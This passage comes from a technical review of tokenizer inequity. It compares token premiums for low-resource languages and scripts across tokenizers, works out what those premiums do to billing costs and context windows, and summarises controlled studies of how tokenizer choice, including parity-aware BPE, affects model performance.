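| *Inherited Weights* | 27 articles of the Universal Declaration | Seven | With GPT-4o: Quechua 1.59, Guarani 2.11, Amharic 6.76 |

GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family share a tokenizer, so the last four rows describe the same vocabulary.

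Teklehaymanot and Nejdl report that Myanmar script needs nearly seven times as many tokens as Latin script. Their Latin-script figure of 50 tokens is an average over all languages in that script, and English needs only about 26 for the same sentences, judging by the counts of Arimbur and colleagues. Myanmar script therefore needs about 13.5 times as many tokens as English, which fits the results of Petrov and colleagues. The figure of three to five times for non-Latin scripts in Teklehaymanot and Nejdl's abstract is far too low for the worst cases.

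In India, the smaller languages that share Devanagari with Hindi have only slightly higher token premiums than Hindi. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premiums for Bhojpuri, Magahi, Awadhi and Maithili are 1.71 to 1.77. Odia and Santali, which have their own scripts, have the highest premiums, and Santali's is higher than the 12.76 it had with GPT-4's tokenizer. Mizo, which uses Latin script, has a premium between 1.78 and 2.06 with all nine tokenizers.

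The increase in tokens for French is modest, but it is larger for the regional languages. Occitan needs about 20% more tokens than French, Breton 45%, Walloon 90% and Tahitian 130%. Serval describes these figures as rough estimates, because the Universal Declaration is a single short document and nobody checked that its versions match sentence by sentence.

Roy and colleagues chose programming help because its texts mix ordinary language with code. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but 4.50 and 4.44 times as many with those of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Yoruba had the highest ratio to English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it uses Latin script. The Yoruba figure is less certain because its texts were machine-translated and checked for obvious errors, while speakers checked the Bengali and Hindi texts.

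The texts kept Python error names in English, as Bengali teachers do, which lowers the premium. Among items with at least 75% Bengali letters, the premium for short phrases rose from 1.65 to 2.11. Roy and colleagues also suggest that commercial providers have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than open-weight developers have, but results for newer open models do not support this. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports a Tamil premium of 7.65 for Llama 3 but 1.47 for Gemma 3, below the 1.98 that Arimbur and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

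### Different counts, different premiums

Somide's premiums are ratios of tokens per word, although the paper describes them as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning. These are equal only if a translation has as many words as the English original. *Inherited Weights* compares total tokens instead, and the languages rank in a different order even with the same tokenizer.

| Language | Somide: tokens per word | *Inherited Weights*: total tokens |
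|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

The texts also differ, but the changes go in the direction expected from the word counts. Zulu and Kinyarwanda express a lot in each word, so they appear to need more tokens when measured per word. Yoruba and Hausa spread the same content over more words, so they appear to need fewer. Somide found a correlation of 0.9998 with results from a second corpus, SIB-200, but this is not an independent check because SIB-200 takes its sentences from FLORES. Comparisons between tokenizers for a single language are sound because the number of words cancels out.

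A second distortion arises when a tokenizer encodes English poorly, because a higher English baseline lowers the premium for every other language. Sarvam-1, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has a Marathi premium of only 1.07, but it needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Arimbur and colleagues therefore also divide Sarvam-1's Marathi count by GPT-4o's English count, which raises the premium to 1.25.

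*Inherited Weights* does not make this correction when it reports that the Portuguese-based tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, is more efficient than global tokenizers for most Latin-script languages of the Global South. Tucano's premium for Guarani is 1.61, against 2.11 for GPT-4o. But Tucano encodes English inefficiently, as Portuguese takes only 0.64 times as many tokens as English. For Tucano to encode Guarani in fewer tokens than GPT-4o, it would also have to encode Portuguese in at least 27% fewer. That seems unlikely, since Serval's French-specialised tokenizer used only about 13% fewer tokens on French news than the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. The finding probably reflects Tucano's inefficiency in English more than its efficiency in Guarani.

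### Bytes, scripts and vocabulary entries

As the earlier formula shows, the premium is the product of two factors: how many more bytes the language needs than English, and how much better the tokenizer compresses English bytes. Petrov and colleagues also measured a model that uses one token per byte, so their data gives both factors for GPT-4's tokenizer.

| Language | Token premium | Byte premium | Compression gap |
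|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.4 |
| Tumbuka | 2.57 | 1.32 | 1.9 |
| Bulgarian | 2.64 | 1.89 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 1.60 | 1.9 |
| Burmese | 11.70 | 3.51 | 3.3 |
| Shan | 15.05 | 3.94 | 3.8 |

Bulgarian and Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, have similar premiums for different reasons. Most of Bulgarian's premium comes from its Cyrillic letters, which take two bytes each, while most of Tumbuka's comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary having few entries that match Tumbuka text. Both factors are high for Burmese and Shan.

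Using more bytes per character does not by itself cause a very high premium. N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, takes two bytes per letter, while Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. Yet Somide found a premium of 8.92 for N'Ko with the tokenizer that gives Hindi 1.57. Bambara, a Manding language, has a premium of 1.98 when written in Latin letters. N'Ko's premium is high because it lacks vocabulary entries. Of the eleven tokenizers Somide tested, only Qwen 3's brings N'Ko below 8.6, to 5.96, though its vocabulary is much smaller than Gemma 4's.

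Arimbur and colleagues compared Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages with versions that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters, so only the script differed. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed only 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the original. With GPT-4o's, the two versions needed similar numbers of tokens for most languages. With Sarvam-1's, the Latin version needed 1.55 to 1.86 times as many in the nine Indian languages whose scripts, like Devanagari, descend from Brahmi. The number of tokens a script needs therefore depends mainly on the vocabulary entries that developers give it. Sarvam-30B's tokenizer has a token premium of 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali, so GPT-4o's premiums of 5.01 and 13.72 are avoidable.

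Variš and colleagues similarly concluded in the TokCollate case study that the fit between a language's script and the vocabulary mattered more than the language's resource class. Korean, for example, writes each syllable as one three-byte character, and Llama 4 and Yi-1.5 average 4.6 bytes per Korean token, or about one and a half syllables. The case study relied on bytes per token, but the Indian audit supports its conclusion with measured token premiums. Bhojpuri benefits from vocabulary entries learned from Hindi text, while Odia, although it is the official language of an Indian state, shares its script with no larger language.

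### Diacritics and text encoding

Languages written in Latin script can also have a high token premium. Yoruba marks tones with accents and some vowels with a dot below, and Roy and colleagues suspect that tokenizer vocabularies cover these combinations badly. In Tahitian, writers often use an apostrophe for the glottal stop, which breaks words into fragments, according to Serval. Marks add tokens in other scripts too. Petrov and colleagues cite a Shan word for "you", made up of one consonant and three marks, that takes nine tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, while the English word takes one.

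Some of the cost can come from how the file stores its characters rather than from the language. *Inherited Weights* reports a Vietnamese premium of 4.45 with GPT-4's tokenizer and lists Vietnamese among the languages that GPT-4o still serves badly. Petrov and colleagues found a premium of 2.45 with GPT-4's tokenizer on FLORES-200. In *Inherited Weights*, only Qwen2.5 gives a low figure, 1.47. Qwen's tokenizer first combines letters and separate accent marks into single characters, so the most likely explanation is that the Vietnamese file stores its accents separately. Serval and Somide prevent this problem by converting all text to the combined form before counting.

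### Training data and vocabulary size

Serval tested the effect of training data directly by training 50,000-entry BPE tokenizers on 48 million bytes of European Parliament text and varying only the share of French. The French premium fell from about 1.82 with no French to 1.17 with 25% French. Most of the gain came from that first 25%, since raising the share to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. The test covered only two languages, which share an alphabet and many words, so a vocabulary for a hundred languages may not behave the same way.

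Somide attributes the fall in the Ethiopic premium, from 9.26 in Llama 3.1 to 3.24 in Llama 4, to a larger vocabulary. But Meta also trained Llama 4 on ten times as many multilingual tokens, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. A larger vocabulary also doesn't lower the premium for every language. GPT-4o's vocabulary is twice as large as GPT-4's, and the Marathi premium fell from 5.04 to 1.82, but the Santali premium rose. Sarvam-1 encodes Marathi in fewer tokens than GPT-4o does, with a vocabulary of only 68,096 entries.

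### Premiums between single-language tokenizers

In a shared vocabulary, a language's high premium may simply reflect how little of its text the developers included. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, removed this factor. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on 300 megabytes of text in a single language, and used the same training procedure for each vocabulary size and algorithm. They then counted how many tokens each tokenizer needed for its own language's version of FLORES-200. The counts varied widely with both BPE and Unigram and at every vocabulary size, so unequal data is not the whole cause. Ahia and colleagues had seen a similar result when they trained tokenizers on parallel text in different scripts.

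Arnett and colleagues first tested whether the content of the training text explains the differences in token counts. Token overlap between the training and test texts was the best single predictor, explaining 24% of the variance in token counts at a vocabulary of 65,536. But when they retrained tokenizers on parallel text for seven languages with high counts, the counts fell by only about 1%. So the overlap is probably not a cause, or the measure captures something else, such as how varied the tokens are.

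Vocabulary size mattered more. Larger vocabularies generally reduced token counts, but the spread between languages was not significantly smaller at the largest size than at the smallest. The team then estimated from each language's curve how many entries it would need to reach 56,000 tokens. With these individual sizes, the variance in token counts between languages was only about 15% of what it was when every tokenizer had 32,768 entries.

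The third factor was the proportion of spaces, which explained 16% of the variance. Most BPE tokenizers split text at spaces before they merge anything, so every word takes at least one token, and a language that uses more words for the same content has a higher minimum. Tokenizers that allow a token to span several words used fewer tokens on average and varied less between languages at every size. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) found that multi-word tokens saved 14.2% of tokens in Hindi, 8.8% in English and 3.0% in Marathi. The difference between Hindi and Marathi fits the way they are written, since Marathi attaches many endings to the noun that Hindi writes as separate words.

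This is also the best evidence on how word structure affects token counts. The high figures for Zulu, Xhosa and Shona come mostly from counting tokens per word. Somide attributes them to dense morphology, but Zulu needs fewer tokens in total than Hausa or Yoruba. Long words even have an advantage when tokens can't cross spaces, provided the vocabulary contains suitable parts.

After these changes, the length of the translation and the number of bytes per character still had significant effects. Serval's figures for French show the effect of length. The French news text has 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and the tokenizers use 1.11 to 1.33 times as many tokens per character for French. Multiplying the two gives the premiums of 1.31 to 1.58. A tokenizer that used the same number of tokens per character for both languages would still have a premium of 1.18.

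The three predictors in Arnett and colleagues' study together explain only 30% of the variance. The study covers the 97 languages with at least 300 megabytes of usable text, which excludes most low-resource languages. For those languages, the audits suggest that the very high premiums come mainly from a lack of vocabulary entries. The single-language tokenizers show that some premium would remain even with equal data.

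### One premium in money and context

Arimbur and colleagues calculate the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 mini was $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. In English, 80 million input tokens cost $20 and 40 million output tokens cost $80, or $100 in total. If the chats are in Odia, both token counts are multiplied by the language's premium of 5.01, and the bill is $501.

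The same ratio reduces how much text fits in the context window. The table extends the calculation to other languages and to the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o, which uses the same tokenizer.

| Language | Premium | Monthly bill | Content that fits, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $100 | 128,000 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | $157 | 81,500 |
| Mizo | 1.81 | $181 | 70,700 |
| Odia | 5.01 | $501 | 25,500 |
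| Santali | 13.72 | $1,372 | 9,300 |

The extra cost is small for short requests. Roy and colleagues put the extra input cost of Yoruba at $0.18 per 1,000 requests at GPT-4o's price, for texts that average about 50 tokens in English.

In long conversations, the extra cost can exceed the token premium. Many applications resend the whole history with each turn, and some providers charge a higher rate for long prompts. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation in which each turn adds content equal to 5,000 tokens in English, with a French premium of 1.41. The French conversation passes the limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. Breton, which needs about twice as many tokens as English, would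 pass the limit at about turn 20, and each turn would then cost about four times as much as in English until the English conversation also passed the limit.

### Closed tokenizers and the actual bill

Most of these audits exclude closed tokenizers. Arimbur and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini, and Somide kept both out of the main results because their counting services returned only totals. Serval included Claude by sending each sentence to Anthropic's counting service, in 7,991 requests, and subtracting the tokens that frame every message. To measure this frame, Serval sent messages containing one, two and three copies of each of seven texts. The text's tokens multiply with each copy but the frame's do not, which showed that the frame was 7 tokens. An earlier draft had subtracted 8, which made every sentence's count one token too low. Anthropic describes the service's counts as estimates.

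Serval measured Claude only on French and Chinese. Claude's French premium of 1.45 is lower than DeepSeek's 1.55, but Claude splits all text into more tokens. The English news text takes 84,000 tokens with Claude and 52,000 to 54,000 with the other tokenizers, and the French version takes 122,000 with Claude and 71,000 with Mistral's tokenizer. A premium therefore does not show which provider is cheaper for a given language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) also compares tokenizer efficiency across 30 languages, including Dzongkha and Kinyarwanda. Serval describes the paper's multipliers as per character, and per-character figures leave out differences in text length.

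Several other things separate a token count from an invoice:

- **Price per token.** The English version of the customer service bot costs 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with Sarvam 105B, a larger difference than nearly any premium.
- **Discounts.** Caching, which lets a provider reuse a prompt it has already processed, lowers the price of the repeated part by 50% to 90% on most platforms, according to Somide. Batch and off-peak rates lower it further.
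- **Fixed English text.** Developers often write the bot's standing instructions in English, and the premium does not apply to them.
- **Exchange rates.** Between January 2024 and June 2026 the Nigerian naira fell from about 900 to 1,360 per dollar, which raised the local cost of an unchanged dollar bill by 51%.

Somide calls the calculated penalty a lower bound because longer texts overflow caches sooner and are harder to process in batches. But English instructions lower the ratio, so the real penalty can be higher or lower than the premium.

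Token counts are also a poor measure of the computing work behind a request. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model on one graphics card, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when the card serves one request as when it serves 70 at once. Providers charge the same in both cases, so a speaker of Odia pays five times as much because providers bill by the token, whatever the request costs them to serve.

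## Does the choice of tokenizer change how well a model learns a small language?

In the largest controlled study so far, by Meister and colleagues, the choice of tokenizer changed how well a model predicted text in all 31 languages, and it usually mattered most in languages with little training text. It is less clear what helps those languages. A model predicts a language worse if the tokenizer's training text lacked it, but it can also do worse if the language makes up an unusually large share of that text.

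### One recipe and 54 tokenizers

In their main comparison, Meister and colleagues changed only the tokenizer. Each model had about 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. The team built 52 of the tokenizers, each from 10 gigabytes of text, and took the other two from the existing models Mistral-Nemo and Llama 3. The tokenizers differ in four respects:

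- the algorithm, which may be BPE, Unigram or a newer method such as SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words
- the rules that divide text into chunks before any merging, and the treatment of accented letters
- the encoding, which is UTF-8 for all but three
- the training text, which ranges from English alone to a sample of every language in a large web collection

The rest of the 123 models include reruns from different random starting values, smaller versions and side experiments. The main outcome is bits per byte (BPB) on FLORES+, measured separately for each language. The reruns show how much a score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.0023 for one language.

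All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose tokenizers split text into fewer tokens trained on more text. This accounts for part of a tokenizer's effect. When the team retrained selected pairs on equal amounts of text, the result reversed in one of 25 comparisons.

### How large the differences are

The language accounts for 99.4% of the variance in BPB across all combinations of tokenizer and language, because BPB differs widely between languages with any tokenizer. Tokenizers still affect BPB, but the effect shows up only within a single language. The spread across the 54 tokenizers was larger than chance variation in all 31 languages. It was largest in Chinese, with a standard deviation of 0.062, followed by Bengali and Korean. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, the spread exceeded chance variation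 in 21 of 24 languages.

The choice of tokenizer has a modest effect on average. In the TokEval experiments, which used the same model design, Meister found that BPB averaged over the 31 languages ranged from 1.155 with the best of 46 tokenizers to 1.201 with the worst, a difference of 4%. The difference can be much larger for a single language.

The best tokenizer also depends on the language. Meister and colleagues ranked the 54 tokenizers in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.418, which means that about 71% of tokenizer pairs are typically in the same order for two languages. Sixteen different tokenizers came first in at least one language. Some of this disagreement comes from the test text. Ukrainian had the lowest average agreement with other languages on FLORES+, at 0.099, but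 its average was 0.309 on ordinary web text.

Tokenizer rankings largely agreed across the ten languages with the smallest shares of text, which makes the choice easier for a developer who cares about those languages. The tokenizer that ranked first on the 31-language average ranked 11th or better in each of the ten.

### Why languages with little text are more sensitive

Languages with a smaller share of the model's training text tended to vary more in BPB across tokenizers. The rank correlation was −0.52 over all 31 languages and −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. Chinese was the main exception, with the sixth-largest share and the widest spread. In bits per sentence, which is better for comparing languages, Bengali and Tamil varied most, followed by Chinese.

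Chance and script could also explain part of the pattern. Scores in languages with little text vary more by chance, so some of the wider spread is noise. Most of the languages with the smallest shares of the training text also use non-Latin scripts. Taken alone, script (Latin or non-Latin) explains 17% of the variance in the spread, and share of the training text explains 8%. Meister and colleagues conclude that 31 languages are too few to separate the two effects.

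These languages are also scarce only because the experiment limited their text. The Tamil sample was 17 megabytes, or 1,831 documents, but Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, count 1.9 billion Tamil words in FineWeb2, the web collection from which Meister and colleagues took their sample. The Tamil results therefore simulate, but do not test, what may happen to a language that really has so little text.

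### Leaving a language out

To test the effect of leaving languages out of tokenizer training, Meister and colleagues trained tokenizers on English only, on the six languages with the most text, on 21 languages and on all 31, but trained every language model on all 31. BPB was higher for every language when the tokenizer had not trained on it. The increase was largest for Chinese (0.264) and Korean (0.088). It tended to be larger for languages with less text, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not significant across all languages. Among the 15 languages that exactly two of the restricted tokenizers left out, the correlation was −0.63 and significant.

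Exclusion also removed about 18% of the text that the median language's model would otherwise have read, and the languages that lost the most text had the largest penalties.

Exclusion is among the most harmful choices a developer can make. The table compares some of the 25 single changes with a matched BPE tokenizer, using BPB averaged over the 31 languages. Differences below about 0.0034 could be due to chance.

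| Change to the tokenizer | Change in average BPB |
|---|---|
| Train on English only | +0.0386 |
| Use Unigram instead of BPE | +0.0323 |
| Train on six languages | +0.0202 |
| Use parity-aware BPE | +0.0200 |
| Train mostly on code | +0.0189 |
| Use SuperBPE | +0.0130 |
| Train on 21 languages | +0.0121 |
| Separate all punctuation marks | +0.0048 |
| Store accented letters in one form | −0.0019 |

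The Unigram figure may overstate the difference, because the software that the team used trains worse Unigram tokenizers than the original program does.

Covering more languages barely hurt results for the large ones. Going from six languages to 31 lowered BPB in 30 of the 31, while English changed by less than chance variation. In a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, the last few thousand English entries are rare words that save few tokens, so English loses little when other languages take their place.

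### Giving a language more

If exclusion hurts, a larger share might be expected to help. Meister and colleagues tried this in two ways, and BPB rose both times.

First, they gave the 30 languages other than English equal weights in the tokenizer's training text. In all five pairs of tokenizers they compared, average BPB rose by 0.003 to 0.018 in the 15 languages that previously had the least.

Then they inverted the shares, so that the languages with the least text for the model had the most text for the tokenizer. Tamil, which got the largest share, needed 62% fewer tokens per word than with the reference tokenizer. Yet its BPB rose by 0.267, the largest rise of any language and more than 100 times the usual chance variation. BPB generally rose more for languages with less training text (rank correlation −0.59), and the team found no such significant pattern when it assigned the same shares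 to languages at random.

The models had gone through their training text two to three times, so the team repeated the experiment with a larger mixture in which no document occurred twice.

| Language | BPB change, repeated text | BPB change, no repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | Within 0.01 of zero |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
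| Average of 31 | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Without repetition, about half of Tamil's rise disappeared, and the rises were no longer larger for languages with less text. The results with repeated text are more relevant to minority languages, since developers who have little text in a language usually have to repeat it.

### Why more vocabulary can hurt

One explanation is that the added tokens are too rare to learn. A model stores each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts whenever the token occurs in training, so a long Tamil token that occurs five times gets only five small adjustments. Meister proposed this explanation in the TokEval paper without testing it, and Meister and colleagues suspect the same cause for Tamil.

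A test in the paper's appendix found that rare tokens explain little of the rise in BPB. With the inverted tokenizer, 2.6% of the tokens in the Tamil test sentences had appeared ten times or fewer in training. These tokens were hard to predict, but they account for at most 13.6% of the rise, which was spread over the whole vocabulary. Tokens that were identical in both tokenizers, and about equally frequent in training, took 1.61 times as many bits to encode with the inverted one.

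The 13.6% includes only the bits for the rare tokens themselves. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a poorly learned token could also make the tokens after it harder to predict, which the test does not measure.

Another part of the rise comes from the model being trained on fewer Tamil tokens, since the inverted tokenizer packs Tamil text into fewer of them. When the team added text until the token count matched the reference model's, the rise fell by about a third, from 0.267 to 0.181.

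Meister and colleagues leave open the hypothesis that a model may overfit its embeddings of longer, more specialised tokens, because these tokens occur in fewer different contexts and the model sees those contexts repeatedly. That would explain why repetition did the most damage in Tamil and Bengali, but not why half of Tamil's rise remained without repetition.

Results for languages with no training text fit the same pattern. Four tokenizers learned their vocabulary from a sample of FineWeb2's full range of languages, while the models still trained on 31. In 183 other FLORES+ languages, average BPB was 0.20 to 0.42 higher than with matching tokenizers trained without those languages. Meister suggests in the TokEval paper that a model falling back on single bytes makes cautious guesses, while one given longer tokens from an unfamiliar language treats them like similar tokens from its training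 languages and makes confident mistakes. Such mistakes raise BPB sharply. A developer who adds a minority language to the tokenizer but has no text for the model should therefore expect a lower token count and worse predictions.

*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) helps to show when extra vocabulary is useful. It trained models on four language pairs with four tokenizers. The tokenizers that covered fewer languages, and so had more entries for each, gave lower BPB in every pair. They also made the model's internal representations of the two languages more alike, and about three quarters of this increase in similarity remained when comparing models of equal quality. The models trained on up to 23 billion tokens, so each language probably had far more text than Tamil did in the 31-language mixture.

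*Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) tested a tokenizer that divides vocabulary more evenly among languages, using a model that encodes text rather than generating it. The gains were clear for languages with medium or large amounts of training text and small for those with the least. Together with the Tamil result, this suggests that extra vocabulary helps a language only if the model has enough text to learn the new tokens.

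### Parity-aware BPE

Parity-aware BPE, the variant by Foroutan and colleagues that always merges for the worst-compressed language, aims for equal cost directly. It looks for the list of merges *m* that makes the worst-served language as cheap as possible:

maximise over *m*: min over languages ℓ of (sentences in ℓ / tokens in ℓ)

The program works towards this goal one merge at a time. Suppose that the average sentence in a parallel corpus takes 30 tokens in English, 45 in Malay and 110 in Tamil. The program selects Tamil, counts neighbouring pairs in the Tamil training text only, and merges the most frequent pair. It applies the new merge to every language and measures the average tokens per sentence again. It keeps selecting Tamil until another language has the highest average. The method changes only how the vocabulary is learned, and the finished tokenizer runs like any other.

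Under this rule, a language can run out of useful merges and still need the most tokens for the same content, and the program would then choose it for every remaining merge. Foroutan and colleagues therefore offer a variant that limits how often the same language can be chosen within a recent window of merges. Another variant starts with ordinary BPE and switches to the parity rule partway through.

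The method has its intended effect on cost, and Foroutan and colleagues found no systematic loss of quality across 12 multilingual benchmarks. Meister, a co-author of that paper, later obtained a less favourable result with TokEval. The table compares five of TokEval's tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Gini coefficient | Tokens per word | Average BPB, 31 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, proportional shares | 0.126 | 4.34 | 1.159 |
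| BPE, equal shares | 0.048 | 4.07 | 1.164 |
| Parity-aware BPE with both variants | 0.030 | 3.95 | 1.177 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 0.017 | 3.99 | 1.186 |
| BPE, English only | 0.269 | 9.57 | 1.201 |

The basic parity-aware tokenizer had the lowest Gini coefficient, with almost no inequality. But its average BPB was worse than that of every tokenizer except those that used Unigram or were trained only on English. Its BPB was 2.3% higher than that of ordinary BPE, while the average sentence shrank from about 42 tokens to 36. Equal shares removed more than half of the inequality and raised average BPB by only 0.4%.

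### A test in Southeast Asia

Lee and colleagues independently tested the method on English and ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 203 gigabytes of text, in which about 90% of the sentences were in English. They also tested MYTE, which replaces the usual byte codes with codes for the meaningful parts of words.

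| | BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 |
| Average token premium over English | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Tokens in the training text (billions) | 72 | 82 | 269 |
| HellaSwag, English sentence completion (%) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 44.5 |
| XNLI, inference in several languages (%) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| XCOPA, causes and effects in several languages (%) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 |
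| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 |

Parity-aware BPE scored below ordinary BPE on all eight averages that the paper reports, of which the table shows five. Most of the gaps are small, and the one on PIQA, an English test of everyday physical reasoning, is not statistically significant. Still, the consistent direction of the gaps suggests that the method lowers performance slightly. It also needed 14% more tokens for the same text, because it gives fewer vocabulary entries to English, which makes up most of the text. MYTE was best at translation, but its training took more than four times as much computing time as ordinary BPE's.

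The parity-aware tokenizer also became less equal as its vocabulary grew. From 45,000 to 135,000 entries, the gap in tokens between English and the other languages widened by 36%, and the average premium rose from 1.15 to 1.25. Lee and colleagues explain that the rule protects only the language that needs the most tokens and does not stop English token counts from falling. These counts can fall even if no merge is chosen for English, because merges chosen for Malay or Tagalog also apply to English text in the same alphabet. The gap widened even on the sentences that had guided the merges, so a mismatch with new text is not the cause. Ordinary BPE became more equal, with its premium falling from 1.93 to 1.61, but at the largest size it was still far less equal than the parity-aware tokenizer.

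### Equal cost as a goal in itself

Foroutan and colleagues argue that equal cost across languages matters whether or not it improves the model. Speakers of a language with a high token premium pay more, and they also wait longer for answers because processing time grows with the number of tokens.

In five languages whose scripts attach vowel signs to consonants (Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai), ordinary BPE needed 2.18 times as many tokens as English on average, and parity-aware BPE needed 1.22 times as many. A workload that costs $100 in English would cost $218 with ordinary BPE and $122 with parity-aware BPE. The penalty that Lee and colleagues give as 1.68 times the English cost actually compares these languages with the Latin-script ones. For many users, saving $96 would outweigh losing a point or two on a benchmark.

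Providers could also equalise bills by changing their prices instead of the tokenizer, but that would not speed up answers or fit more text into the context window, so there is still a case for equal token counts. A stronger objection is that a cheap model is of little use if it handles the language badly. The inverted tokenizer encoded Tamil in far fewer tokens but made it much harder to predict. Equal token counts are worth pursuing up to the point where such losses begin, which depends on how much text the model has in each language. Meister and colleagues recommend proportional shares as the starting point.

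### The limits of small models

All of these controlled experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Meister and colleagues tested a single architecture, one vocabulary size and, for most tokenizers, one training run. Larger models may be better at making up for a poor tokenizer, but nobody has repeated the 54-tokenizer comparison at a larger scale. Results from small models may not carry over. In the TokEval experiments, about one in eight pairs of tokenizers swapped order between 0.6 and 1.27 billion parameters, more than between the smaller sizes.

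The models were also too weak for most tests of ability. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer choices per question, they scored 23% to 27%, while guessing would score 25%. On XCOPA, where guessing would score 50%, no tokenizer scored above 59% in any language. The study therefore shows that tokenizers change how well a model predicts text, but it leaves open how much they change what the model can do for a speaker of Tamil or Catalan.

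Results for single languages are the least stable. When the team retrained ten of the tokenizers' models without repeated text, the ranking by 31-language average hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93), but the correlation was only 0.23 for Hindi and −0.11 for Chinese. The best tokenizer for a language under one training recipe may not be the best under another.

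## Can tokenizer metrics predict how well a model will perform?

Developers can use intrinsic metrics to screen tokenizers for text prediction if the models are trained with the same recipe. No metric has yet predicted task scores reliably across different models, tasks and languages. Both conclusions come from 2026 studies whose main results seem to contradict each other.

In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (October 2026), Lopardo, Salim and colleagues tested 29 metrics on 159 models in nine languages and found that none reliably predicted performance. In their study of 54 tokenizers, Meister and colleagues used nine metrics to predict which of two tokenizers would produce a model that predicts text better. They were right 89% of the time for tokenizers not used to fit the prediction.

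Researchers had already disagreed about this for years. In *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2024), Ali, Fromm and colleagues trained models that differed only in their tokenizer settings. Meister reports that the settings significantly affected performance and training cost, and that fertility and parity with English did not reliably predict performance. Chiu cites the same paper as finding a negligible effect on English performance. This is probably a misreading, since the other two 2026 studies cite it as evidence that tokenizers matter.

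### 29 metrics on 159 models

Lopardo and colleagues used three collections of models, each designed to show the effect of the tokenizer.

| Collection | Models | Languages | Differences between tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | 14, with 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters | English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian, Farsi | Taken from 14 existing models |
| *Tokenization Is More Than Compression* | 45, with 350 million | English | Algorithm, rules for dividing text, vocabulary size |
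| VISTA | 100, with about 130 or 350 million | English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic, Vietnamese, one per model | BPE or Unigram, 8,192 to 114,688 entries |

In 2025, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues created TokSuite, a set of 14 models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, training budget and starting values. The models were trained on 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Turkish, Chinese, Italian and Farsi. Their tokenizers come from models such as GPT-2, BERT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, BLOOM and XGLM. Vocabulary sizes range from 259 entries, for a byte-level tokenizer, to about 250,000.

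TokSuite tests tokenizers that developers use, but these differ in many ways at once, including algorithm, training text and vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters, so the largest model has almost twice as many as the smallest. None of the five languages is low-resource. Of the nine languages in the whole study, Amharic had the least text, too little to train the larger VISTA models.

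The tokenizer affected performance. Averaged over all benchmarks in a language, the best and worst TokSuite models were 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points apart. On ANALOGICAL, an English test of analogies, scores ranged from 36% to 82%. Vocabulary size explains only part of these differences. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma tokenizers all have about 256,000 entries, but the models that use them were spread across the ranking.

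Lopardo and colleagues then computed the metrics for every tokenizer and compared them with scores on 48 benchmarks, which cover grammar, reasoning, knowledge and other skills. They standardised the scores within each combination of language and task to remove differences in difficulty. Of the 29 metrics, 19 correlated significantly with the scores, but weakly. The strongest correlation, 0.27, was with the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space, which are mostly whole words and beginnings of words. This metric explained about 7% of the variation in scores. After the team accounted for the number of parameters, no metric explained more than an additional 1.5%.

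The correlations also changed sign from task to task. Almost every metric had a positive correlation above 0.5 with at least one task and a moderate negative correlation with another. In the TokSuite models, the slope of the token frequency plot, one of the Zipf-based metrics, had a correlation of −0.48 with English scores on MultiBLiMP, the grammar test. The correlation was +0.26 for Italian and +0.07 for the English VISTA models.

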